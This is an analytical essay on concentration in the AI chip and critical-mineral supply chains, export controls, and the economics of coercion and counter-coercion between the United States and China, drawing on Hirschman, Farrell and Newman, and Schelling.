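# Mutual chokepoints and counter-coercion as limits on one country's leverage over the AI supply chain

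## Who supplies what in AI hardware, and how supply becomes pressure

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips that no country makes alone. Making a typical one involves firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and the equipment around it needs metals that come mostly from Chinese refineries. At several steps in this supply chain, one firm or country supplies nearly the whole world. A government with authority over such a step can threaten to withhold the supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and China has restricted exports of metals and magnets.

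Such a step is usually called a chokepoint, meaning a point in a supply network that one country or a close coalition controls and that buyers cannot replace in the short term. A large market share is a first clue that a step is a chokepoint, but not proof.

### From design software to the data centre

Engineers use specialised design software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. Three firms hold 74% of the market for this software, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's attempt to measure every layer of the AI supply chain on one scale. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but began as an American company.

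A lithography machine then uses light to project the design onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. A factory also needs tools to deposit, etch and inspect each layer. Five firms, most of them American or Japanese, sell about 70% of all such equipment.

Chip fabrication centres on Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other firms' designs, and it held a record 72.5% of that business in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover all chips, including old and simple ones. For leading-edge chips, which include AI chips, Akimitsu puts Taiwan's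 share at 92%, but that figure comes from 2021 research and may now be somewhat high.

An AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their second-quarter revenue shares at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron (the sum is 101% because of rounding). Samsung's share was 21% a quarter earlier, so buyers can move between existing suppliers quite fast. But SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so switching from one to the other does not reduce buyers' dependence on South Korea.

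Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does about 90% of this work. The American designer Nvidia sells about 86% of finished AI accelerators but owns no chip factory. The final stage is the data centre, where the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the cloud market.

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. The score depends on whether one counts firms or countries, and the country count is the one that matters for pressure between governments. With newer market shares,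 high-bandwidth memory scores about 3,900 by firm and about 7,200 by the firms' home countries.

### What flows the other way

The best-known Chinese inputs are the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Their most valuable use is in permanent magnets, which go into electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and data-centre equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the finished magnets. In 2005 it made about half of the magnets.

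Gallium production is even more concentrated. Producers recover the metal in tiny amounts while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material of aluminium. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Schnebele, 2026), puts China's share of primary output at 99%. The United States has produced none since 1987. China's share can overstate its leverage over AI, because the main processor in an AI system is mostly silicon. Gallium goes into a different class of chips, used in lasers, telecommunications, defence electronics and some high-performance computers. Supply has also been harder to cut off than the share suggests. China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025, yet American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, to an estimated 25,000 kilograms, at an average price about 30% higher.

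China's share of germanium production is smaller, around 60%. USGS's *Germanium* (2026) lists fibre optics first among American uses, ahead of infrared optics and semiconductors. Fibre-optic links carry the traffic within and between data centres.

Graphite forms the negative electrode of most lithium-ion batteries, which data centres use for backup power and grid operators use to store electricity. China supplies 93% of battery-grade graphite, according to IISD (2026), a profile of the graphite industry by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. It holds only about a third of the world's reserves. Synthetic graphite, made from petroleum coke, doesn't help much, since China also accounts for 91 to 94% of the battery-grade synthetic material by Akimitsu's figures. China is also the largest maker of lithium-ion batteries, and Skillings, a mining trade publication, notes that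 its October 2025 export rules extended to these batteries and the equipment for producing them.

The gap between China's share of reserves and its share of refining appears in every mineral for which Akimitsu has both figures. It is widest for cobalt, where China has 1.3% of the ore and refines 79% of the metal. China's position therefore rests largely on refining plants, which other countries could in principle build, though few have. Across the main energy minerals, the top refining country's average share rose from 68% in 2020 to 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Rare earths were an exception, with concentration falling slightly after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. Some vulnerable inputs come from outside China. Chipmakers need helium, and conflict in the Middle East disrupted production in Qatar, the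 largest exporter.

It may seem odd that such small markets could matter. American imports of gallium metal were worth about $15 million in 2025, a rounding error next to the chip industry. Akimitsu's explanation starts from the share of a product's cost that goes on one input. Call the product's unit cost $C$, the input's price $p$, and the input's share of the cost $\theta$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

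or in words, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta$ per cent. Suppose a metal makes up a thousandth of the cost of a device. If its price triples, the device costs about 0.2% more, and hardly anyone notices. If the metal doesn't arrive at all, the factory can't build the device at any price. The danger with hardware minerals lies in losing the supply, and a high price is mostly an irritation.

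The damage from losing a supplier depends on how long it takes to replace it. For minerals, this time can be estimated from records. Akimitsu cites four to five years to build a mine at a known deposit, and a decade or more from discovery to first output. Refineries and magnet plants also face delays, because few firms outside China make the equipment and delivery can take several years. The times for chips are much rougher judgements based on how long ASML and TSMC took to build their own capabilities, since nobody has yet replaced either company.

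| Input | Main controller | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States (three firms, 74%) | Several years |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands (ASML, 100%) | A decade or more; ASML itself took about two |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan (about 92%) | About four years for a new TSMC plant; longer for a newcomer |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (two firms, about 83%) | Months to switch among the three makers; years for a fourth |
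| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC, about 90%) | A few years |
| AI accelerators | United States (Nvidia, 86%) | Months to a few years; rival designs exist |
| Rare-earth refining and magnets | China (91% and 94%) | Past 2035 on present plans |
| Gallium | China (99%) | A few years; needs recovery units at existing alumina plants, no new mine |
| Germanium | China (about 60%) | A few years; zinc plants can recover it |
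| Battery-grade graphite | China (93%) | Four to five years for a mine, plus a processing plant |

The rare-earth entry comes from the IEA's projections. Even with planned expansions, existing operations outside China would meet about half of the rest of the world's 2035 demand for mined material, a quarter for refined material and less than a fifth for magnets.

### Why networks grow hubs, and what governments do with them

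The political scientists Farrell and Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the article that gave the subject its name, that global economic networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs. Governments with authority over those hubs, they wrote, can use them against others. Many scholars had long expected trade to make coercion harder, because if all countries depended on each other, power would be spread out and any country that cut ties would hurt itself.

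Their argument begins with how networks grow. A network is a set of points, or nodes, with ties between them. A newcomer is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, because that is where the partners are. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, so users gather in one place. A firm at the centre sees more transactions and learns faster than its rivals, which attracts still more business and extends its early lead. Once a hub exists, a single user has little reason to leave it, since a rival is worth joining only if many others move at the same time.

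Governments don't have to plan for this kind of power. Firms build hubs to save money, and officials later discover how they can use them. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, thinks such power may arise only if officials discover it late. Countries join a network run by private firms without much worry, but they are wary of a pipeline run by a foreign state.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a government can use a hub. In the panopticon effect, it reads the information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts an adversary off from the hub. Both uses require physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's operators obey. If the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the governments concerned may have to act together.

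Their first case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that has carried payment instructions between banks since 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. SWIFT refused when an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to its records in 1992. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the data to trace terrorist financing, an example of the panopticon. SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, when the European Union, under American pressure and with its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, barred it from serving listed Iranian banks. The banks lost their main channel for international payments, and getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's chief aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

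The authors read this as a joint exercise of power that either side would have struggled to carry out alone. The events of 2018 fit that reading less well. The United States left the deal and threatened new sanctions, the EU objected, and SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions anyway. Fear of American penalties seems to have mattered more than the location of SWIFT's headquarters.

The internet is the second case. About 300 cables carry 97% of traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data, even though the internet was designed to have no centre. American agencies made full use of this concentration for surveillance. Under the PRISM programme they could compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' records, and telecommunications firms helped them copy data in bulk from the cables. But they did not cut other countries off.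 The US government had largely committed itself to leaving internet companies alone, and had no ready legal means of ordering them to exclude a foreign state.

The cases support the second requirement, since the US government had comparable reach over two networks but used one for both purposes and the other only for surveillance. The support isn't conclusive, because American officials also believed that an open internet served American interests and might have held back even if they had had the legal tools. Farrell and Newman present the cases as a test of whether the theory is plausible.

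The theory may not fully carry over to metals and machines. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, such as oil. Drezner warns that commentators now call almost anything weaponised, and notes that dependence between two countries is easier to escape than dependence on a network, because a buyer can look for another seller. Chip fabrication looks much like a hub, because TSMC learns from every customer's orders and the cost of a factory keeps newcomers out. Rare earths and gallium fit less well. Buyers don't gain when others use the same refinery, and China's position owes more to low prices, which drove producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan to give up gallium. The two requirements still seem to apply in both cases, though: a government needs authority over the supplier and an agency that can make the supplier stop.

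### The tools: licences, lists and rules that reach abroad

The basic instrument is the export licence. A government publishes a list of controlled goods, and exporters must apply for permission to sell them abroad, usually naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve, refuse or delay the application. China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, more than a year before it banned their sale to the United States.

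An entity list restricts exports by customer rather than by type of good. The best-known one is kept by the US Commerce Department. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company any item covered by American export rules, and for many of these companies, officials refuse most applications. The Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

Both tools would be of limited use to Washington if they stopped at the American border, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. A third kind of rule therefore covers goods made abroad. The American version, the foreign direct product rule, requires a US licence for certain foreign-made items if their makers used American technology or software, or a plant that depends on American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such equipment, so the rule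 can cover a chip that never enters the United States. In October 2025 China announced a similar rule for foreign-made parts that contain Chinese rare earths or whose makers used Chinese processing technology, but suspended it the following month.

China's refineries and magnet plants are mostly on its own territory and under the authority of its own officials. American power over chips, by contrast, depends on equipment in other countries' factories and on the cooperation of Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese authorities. This extends Washington's reach, but it also means that more governments could object.

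In sanctions research, the sender is the state that applies pressure first and the target is the state under pressure. If the United States is the sender and China is the target, China has a chokepoint of its own that it can threaten to use in return. When does such a counter-threat make the sender back down, and when does it only add to the damage on both sides? If the two governments signed an agreement to limit, test or monitor dangerous AI development, would the power to cut off each other's supplies help them keep it or give each of them another way to break it?

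## What makes a supplier hard to replace

The economist Albert Hirschman gave an early account of trade as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He pointed out that a country can always stop trading, and that its partners will concede something to prevent this. How much they concede depends on what they gain from the trade and how hard it would be to find another partner. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only one or two per cent of Germany's imports. Both countries gained from the trade, but Bulgaria had far more to lose. Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade among many partners, and he devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which Akimitsu used to compare the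 layers of the AI supply chain, is derived from his index.

Bulgaria's problem was trade dependence, which is broader than a chokepoint. A country can rely on one partner for most of its trade and still be able to buy or sell each good elsewhere at a somewhat worse price. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has had time to change its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted as far as it can. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil, and the price rises. Both are sensitive to the increase, but if one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is much more vulnerable.

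A country or close coalition holds a chokepoint over a buyer of a particular good if it controls nearly all the supply the buyer can reach, and if replacing that supply would take longer than the buyer's stocks will last. Replacing it can mean finding another seller, using another material or redesigning the product to need less. The same metal may therefore be a chokepoint for a country with two weeks' stock but only a nuisance for a neighbour with two years' stock. A market leader may have a very large share without holding a chokepoint if its rivals can expand production before its customers run out.

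In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) sets three tests. The controlling country must have a near-monopoly, which in his examples means around 90% of the market. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. And the country must be able to do serious harm to the other side while suffering little itself.

The American consumer market fails the first test. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13% of world imports, so a country shut out of it could still sell to the markets that buy the rest. American tariffs sharply reduced what Brazil and China sold to the United States in 2025, yet both countries set records for total exports that year. Canada is much more exposed, since it sends over 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot redirect its pipelines. The problem in Canada's case is the third test, because American refineries and power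 grids need Canadian energy. One estimate put the cost of a 25% tariff on Canada at about $700 per American household. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff on Canadian goods was 3.1%.

Unlike the other two tests, Fishman's third depends on the dispute as well as on the supply. A supplier can be impossible to replace and still be unable to carry out its threat without doing itself too much harm. The balance of harm can also shift quickly. Before the 2026 war, analysts doubted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, because mines would have blocked Iran's own oil exports too. Iran instead hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers carrying its own oil kept sailing, while those carrying oil from other Gulf states held back. It therefore seems better to define a chokepoint by the first two tests, and to treat the third as a question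 about whether its owner can use it without too much harm to itself.

### How power grows with market share

Fishman's figure of 90% is a rule of thumb. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, offer a formula. In their model a dominant country, the hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from its inputs unless they do something costly, such as paying a transfer or dropping a customer. A firm that complies keeps its access. A firm that refuses avoids the demand but must manage without the inputs. It will comply as long as complying costs less than losing access, so the loss from a cut-off is the most the hegemon can extract. Clayton and colleagues call this loss the hegemon's power:

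$$\text{Power} = \log V - \log V^{o}$$

Here $V$ is the firm's profit with access, before it has met any demands, and $V^{o}$ is its profit without access.

The simplest case is a country that imports one input from several suppliers. Let $\omega$ be the hegemon's share of the country's spending on that input. Let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If $\sigma$ is 6, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cuts relative purchases from it by about 6%.

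In this standard trade model, the average price of the imported basket, $P$, has a convenient property. The quantity $P^{1-\sigma}$ is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing the hegemon therefore leaves a fraction $1-\omega$ of the sum:

$$P_{\text{after}}^{\,1-\sigma} = (1-\omega)\,P_{\text{before}}^{\,1-\sigma}$$

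Solving for the price increase and taking logs gives

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}} = \frac{-\log(1-\omega)}{\sigma-1}$$

The table shows this calculation for three market shares, using the elasticities of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services that Clayton and colleagues adopt.

| Hegemon's share | $-\log(1-\omega)$ | Price multiple for goods | Price multiple for finance |
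|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.58 | 19 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 2.51 | about 370 |

A fall in market share from 99% to 90% halves the power, since 4.61 is twice 2.30. The next forty points, from 90% to 50%, reduce it by less than the first nine. A new supplier with a tenth of the market would barely show up in the trade statistics, but it could do more to weaken the threat than all later diversification. Power climbs faster and faster as the share nears 100%, where the formula gives an infinite price, but there is no threshold at 90% or anywhere else.

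Nobody would pay 370 times the old price for anything, of course. Buyers would turn to domestic suppliers or spend their money on something else, and the full formula allows for this. For a single input it is

$$\text{Power} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\;\Omega\;\frac{1}{1-\varsigma}\,\log\!\left(1-\Omega_R+\Omega_R\,(1-\omega)^{\frac{\varsigma-1}{\sigma-1}}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ is the input's share of total spending, $\Omega_R$ is the part of that spending that goes abroad, and $\varsigma$ measures how easily buyers swap foreign supplies for domestic ones. The first fraction converts higher costs into lost profit. Clayton and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.8, which makes it 4, and for goods they set $\varsigma$ at 3.

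If the country buys everything abroad, $\Omega_R$ is 1 and the halving result holds exactly. If it buys half at home, a fall in the hegemon's share from 99% to 90% reduces power by about a third. Domestic production already weakens the threat, so a rival foreign supplier reduces it by less.

Clayton and colleagues apply the formula to 2019 data and find that nearly all of China's power comes from trade in goods, while finance is an important source of American power. The contrast is sharper when they assume that American allies join in. This coalition, which includes Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the euro area, often supplies more than 80% or 90% of a country's imported financial services. Financial services are also hard to substitute, which makes the coalition's high share a greater source of power. Distance matters too. The United States has strong power over nearby Mexico, as China does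 over nearby Vietnam.

We can learn rather little about chips or magnets from these estimates, because they put all goods and non-financial services into one category. A near-monopoly in one metal doesn't show up in a category that broad, as the authors acknowledge for rare earths, and neither does one in advanced chips. The formula also multiplies everything by the input's share of spending, so it assigns almost no power to the supplier of an input that costs almost nothing. That is reasonable over several years, and the authors say they are measuring the medium run, after firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, but it poorly describes a supplier's power in the month when a car factory runs out of magnets.

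### Masks, and Japan's rare earths in 2010

When the pandemic began in early 2020, the United States was buying roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China and making less than a tenth at home. China kept its masks for its own population, American shelves emptied, and health officials asked the public to leave masks for doctors and nurses. Because masks are simple to make, they were plentiful by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, the closely fitting kind that filters fine particles. Fishman concludes that masks were never a chokepoint. He is right over a year, but for the first few months Americans had no adequate substitute in an epidemic, and a government willing to bargain over masks in March 2020 might have won concessions. China's share was also well below 90%, so the case doesn't show whether ease of production would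 end a true monopoly as quickly.

Rare earths should be a harder test. In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain. Soon afterwards, Japanese buyers reported that their rare-earth shipments had stopped at Chinese ports. China was then at the peak of its dominance, mining 97% of the world's lighter rare earths, according to *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, a 2026 International Monetary Fund working paper by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues. Japan had bought 85% of its rare-earth imports from China the year before.

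Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose the episode because conditions for a successful embargo could hardly have been better. They conclude that Japan escaped most of the harm anyway. In their account, the damage from an embargo depends on how concentrated the sellers and buyers are and how easily the buyers can adjust. Japanese companies had several ways to adjust. One of them, Santoku, had stored a year's supply of waste from grinding magnets, which it could recycle if prices rose enough. Its customers asked it to build the stock up to two years' supply rather than start using it. Smuggling was also easy, because the trade is so small that part of one small ship's cargo could meet a good share of Japan's normal demand. Over the following years, manufacturers found ways to use less of the scarcest elements, and mines outside China raised their output.

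Some scholars doubt that China embargoed rare earth exports to Japan at all. The Chinese government denied it, and the political scientist Iain Johnston found no obvious pattern in Japanese customs data. Gholz and Hughes think that Beijing did order a stoppage and that customs offices enforced it unevenly. They add that Japanese firms believed they were facing an embargo, so the case can still show how firms react to one. But if Beijing made only a half-hearted attempt, which Gholz and Hughes admit is possible, Japan's escape is weaker evidence about the strength of China's position and about rare earths in general.

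China's gains are also uncertain. Japan freed the captain within days of the first reports, long before a shortage could have closed factories, so any pressure must have come from fear of what might follow or from other parts of the dispute. China made no progress on the status of the islands. Gholz and Hughes write that China ended the embargo when the captain came home, but Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) says that the stoppage lasted nearly two months, which would mean it continued well after his release. On either account, it was too short to exhaust the largest Japanese stocks, so the effect of a year without Chinese supplies remains unknown.

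Japan then worked to make a repeat less dangerous. Its state minerals agency, JOGMEC, helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas with $250 million in 2011. By 2020, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to 58%, according to Solís and Tagami in *What lessons can be learned from Japan’s critical minerals strategy?*. Under the simple formula, the fall from 85% to 58% cuts China's power by more than half.

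But an average over all the rare earths can mislead. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, reports that Japan still relies on China for high-purity dysprosium and terbium, two of the heavier rare earths, which help magnets stay strong when hot. He also cites a figure of 76% for China's share of all Japanese rare-earth imports in January 2026. That figure covers only one month, when total imports were low, but it doesn't suggest that Japan has ended its reliance on China. Tagami, a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, thinks that for the heavier elements, the cost of clean refining is now a bigger obstacle than finding the ore.

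Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States can break China's hold on rare earths in about two years, while EconoFact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* gives a decade or more for building up domestic processing. These forecasts may be closer than they look. If a small alternative supply removes much of the threat, a country can escape the worst of it years before its own industry can meet all its demand. Two years still seems optimistic for dysprosium and terbium, given that Japan has been trying since 2010 to reduce its dependence on China.

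### What a rare-earth cut-off would cost each side

China earned about $3.4 billion in 2024 from exporting rare earths and magnets. Fishman compares this with an estimate he credits to US Geological Survey researchers, that if the United States lost 30% of its supply of the rare earth neodymium, its GDP would fall by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. On these numbers, China could do over half a trillion dollars of damage to the American economy by giving up a couple of billion in sales.

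The revenue figure covers exports to the whole world, so China would lose only part of it by embargoing the United States alone. But the figure excludes the later loss of customers who never come back and the effects of US retaliation. Retaliation could easily hurt China more than the lost sales.

Fishman's figure for American losses, 2.2% of GDP, looks too high. Bogmans and colleagues count 34 American industries, out of 405, that use rare earths. The exposed part of their production was worth $155 billion in 2017, or 0.8% of GDP. Even if all of it stopped, the direct loss would be well under half of Fishman's figure. Shortages do spread, since a missing magnet can hold up a motor and then the car that needs it, and Bogmans and colleagues built their model to capture this. When they cut the supply of every rare earth by 80%, they find a loss of 1.5% of American GDP over horizons of less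 than a year. Fishman's figure is considerably higher, even though it is for a much smaller cut in only one of the metals.

Other estimates from the Geological Survey are far smaller, but they measure expected losses rather than the full loss from a disruption. Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, modelled more than 1,200 year-long disruptions. In each one, a single country stopped supplying a single mineral. They multiplied each loss by its probability, and the largest result for any mineral was nearly $4.5 billion. A 1% chance of losing $450 billion would give the same result. That figure helps a government decide how much to spend on precautions, but a government that has just lost its supply needs to know the full loss.

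Most of the disagreement about the size of that loss is about how easily manufacturers can do without rare earths. For the short run, Bogmans and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs at 0.015, which means that firms can hardly replace them. This elasticity measures how easily a motor maker can use something other than a rare-earth magnet, whereas the $\sigma$ in the power formula measures how easily a buyer can swap a Chinese magnet for a Japanese one. With higher elasticities, which represent more than five years of adjustment, the average loss across the six countries in the study drops to 0.006% of GDP. This near-zero result depends on the assumed elasticities, but Japan's experience after 2010 is consistent with it. In Keohane and Nye's terms, importers of rare earths are highly sensitive but, given enough years, not very vulnerable.

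Fishman's conclusion still holds with the smaller number. Using the same GDP figure he did, 1.5% of GDP is around $400 billion, more than a hundred times China's export revenue. But a high ratio of economic damage to trade value doesn't guarantee much leverage. A complete stop in Chinese gallium exports would cost the United States about $3.1 billion, according to *Quantifying potential effects of China’s gallium and germanium export restrictions* (2024), a Geological Survey study. That is about 200 times the value of American gallium imports in 2025, a higher ratio than for rare earths, yet it is only about 0.01% of American GDP, which a president could ignore.

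### Access to AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses and government users in allied countries losing access without warning or contractual remedy. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so the outage lasted less than three weeks.

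The order showed that Washington can cut off a model within days. Whether Washington holds a chokepoint depends on what else users could turn to. OpenAI and Google also sell leading models, which the order did not cover. A user who lost access to Anthropic's models could switch to another American company, though moving software across might take some work. Washington could prevent that by restricting all American developers at once.

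The remaining substitutes are mostly Chinese. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No government can switch off a copy already downloaded. British and American government institutes tested how well it could carry out cyber attacks. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best closed models did so about twenty times. The institutes had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller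 gap.

For most office work and programming, a model somewhat behind the best is an acceptable replacement, so losing access looks more like the mask shortage than a shortage of magnets. A model used to defend networks is harder to replace, because being several months behind could matter if the attackers have the better model. China is least vulnerable to this kind of pressure because its own companies build the main alternative. Countries with no leading developer are much more exposed, and the threat might push them towards Chinese models. Fishman thinks American models could become a far-reaching chokepoint if the United States keeps its lead and businesses around the world come to rely on them, though neither condition is certain.

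The June order would also have failed his third test. American customers lost the models along with everyone else, and Anthropic lost their business. Better identity checks would reduce those losses next time.

Open-weight models still need hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and running it for many users takes many processors with fast memory. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. A government that replaces an American model with a downloaded Chinese one would no longer need Washington's permission to use the model, but it might still need it to buy the chips.

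## Counter-coercion and the conditions under which it wins concessions

A country that loses access to American chips can look for other suppliers, smuggle chips in, learn to make its own or retaliate against the United States. Retaliation counts as counter-coercion if its purpose is to make the other country withdraw or soften its measure. China would be using counter-coercion if it stopped selling magnets to American firms and offered to resume once Washington relaxed its chip controls.

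Retaliation can win concessions only if the target offers to resume trade once the sender changes its policy. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) defines economic coercion as a threat or act that disrupts trade unless the other country meets a stated political demand, and the same test applies when the target strikes back. Retaliation without a demand is only punishment, which governments sometimes want because voters like to see their leaders stand firm and other countries may be deterred from doing the same as the sender. But if the sender cannot end the punishment by changing its policy, the punishment gives it no reason to change.

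Outsiders may find it hard to tell punishment from counter-coercion, because governments often keep their demands private. *Just Do It*, a study of Chinese sanctions between 1990 and 2023, reports that China carried out 87% without officially acknowledging them as sanctions, and threatened the other 13% without following through. After the Dalai Lama visited Mongolia in 2002, for example, China restricted traffic across the border for two days, and its foreign ministry blamed technical issues for the stopped trains. Mongolia could presumably guess the reason, but a government that denies applying pressure can hardly say what would end it.

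Much of what targets do under pressure is adaptation, meaning they live with the sender's measure instead of getting it lifted. Turner Ruggi sorts responses to economic pressure into four groups. Retaliation means striking back at the sender. Reconstruction means regaining access to the blocked supply, by smuggling or by giving in. Transition means moving to another supplier or producing at home. Destruction means damaging the network itself, as North Korean hackers have tried to do with international payments. Smuggling and switching suppliers are adaptation. Only retaliation is normally counter-coercion, and only if it comes with a demand.

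Ruggi also borrows the idea of denial from deterrence theory. A target practises denial when it discourages the sender from applying pressure by making that pressure unlikely to work. For example, it might line up a second supplier before a cut-off and let the sender know. Finding one only after the cut-off is adaptation. AidData's *US Sanctions and the Global South* similarly distinguishes offensive resistance, which hurts the sender, from defensive resistance, which limits the damage. Ruggi notes that denial is usually more believable than punishment, because a government that punishes a trading partner also hurts its own firms and consumers. But alternatives take time to build, which is a drawback for a target already under pressure.

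### Compellence and deterrence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses threats to stop an opponent from starting something, from "compellence", his term for using threats to make an opponent change what it is doing. In his example, a driver who parks across a road deters others from coming through, since they would have to choose to crash. Making the parked car move is harder. Another driver has to approach it too fast to stop, while leaving the parked driver just enough time to get out of the way.

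Compellence usually requires the threatening side to act first and keep going until the other side responds. That side must be able to bear the action for as long as the pressure takes to work, whereas a deterrent threat can be far out of proportion because nobody carries it out if it works. Compellence also needs a deadline that is long enough for the opponent to comply but short enough that it has to.

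The demand must also be clear. Schelling observes that "stop where you are" is simple, but "go back" leaves open how far. And the threat must come with an assurance that the pain will stop if the opponent complies, and that a second demand won't follow the first. Without that assurance, the opponent has no real choice. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that soldiers often dislike the idea that coercion depends on the enemy's cooperation. Coercion in trade disputes depends on it too. China can stop selling magnets by itself, but it needs Washington to lift an American chip control.

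A counter-threat can deter, compel or do both. If China warns of a magnet ban before Washington adopts a new chip control, it is trying to deter. If the control is already in force, China is trying to stop something in progress. Schelling says such a threat has some of the character of compellence because the side making it may have to move first. China could do both at once by withholding magnets until Washington lifts an existing control and warning that any further control will bring a wider ban. Schelling thought the distinction could disappear once a fight was under way. In a long exchange of export controls, each government can describe its latest measure as a response to the other's.

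Counter-threats should stop new controls more often than they remove existing ones. A government can drop a planned control and say it never meant to adopt it, but it visibly backs down when it lifts an existing one. *Arms and Influence* gives this visibility as one reason why compellence is harder than deterrence. A government that yields on an existing control may prefer to suspend it or license exceptions, so that it can deny having given way.

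Cutting off supplies is one of the gentler forms of compellence. Schelling compares it to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of evicting the tenant. Little happens on the first day, and no single moment demands a violent response. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France had said it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until the troops withdrew. The army had no other source of supplies, and the threat worked.

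### Why rivals resist, and why records understate success

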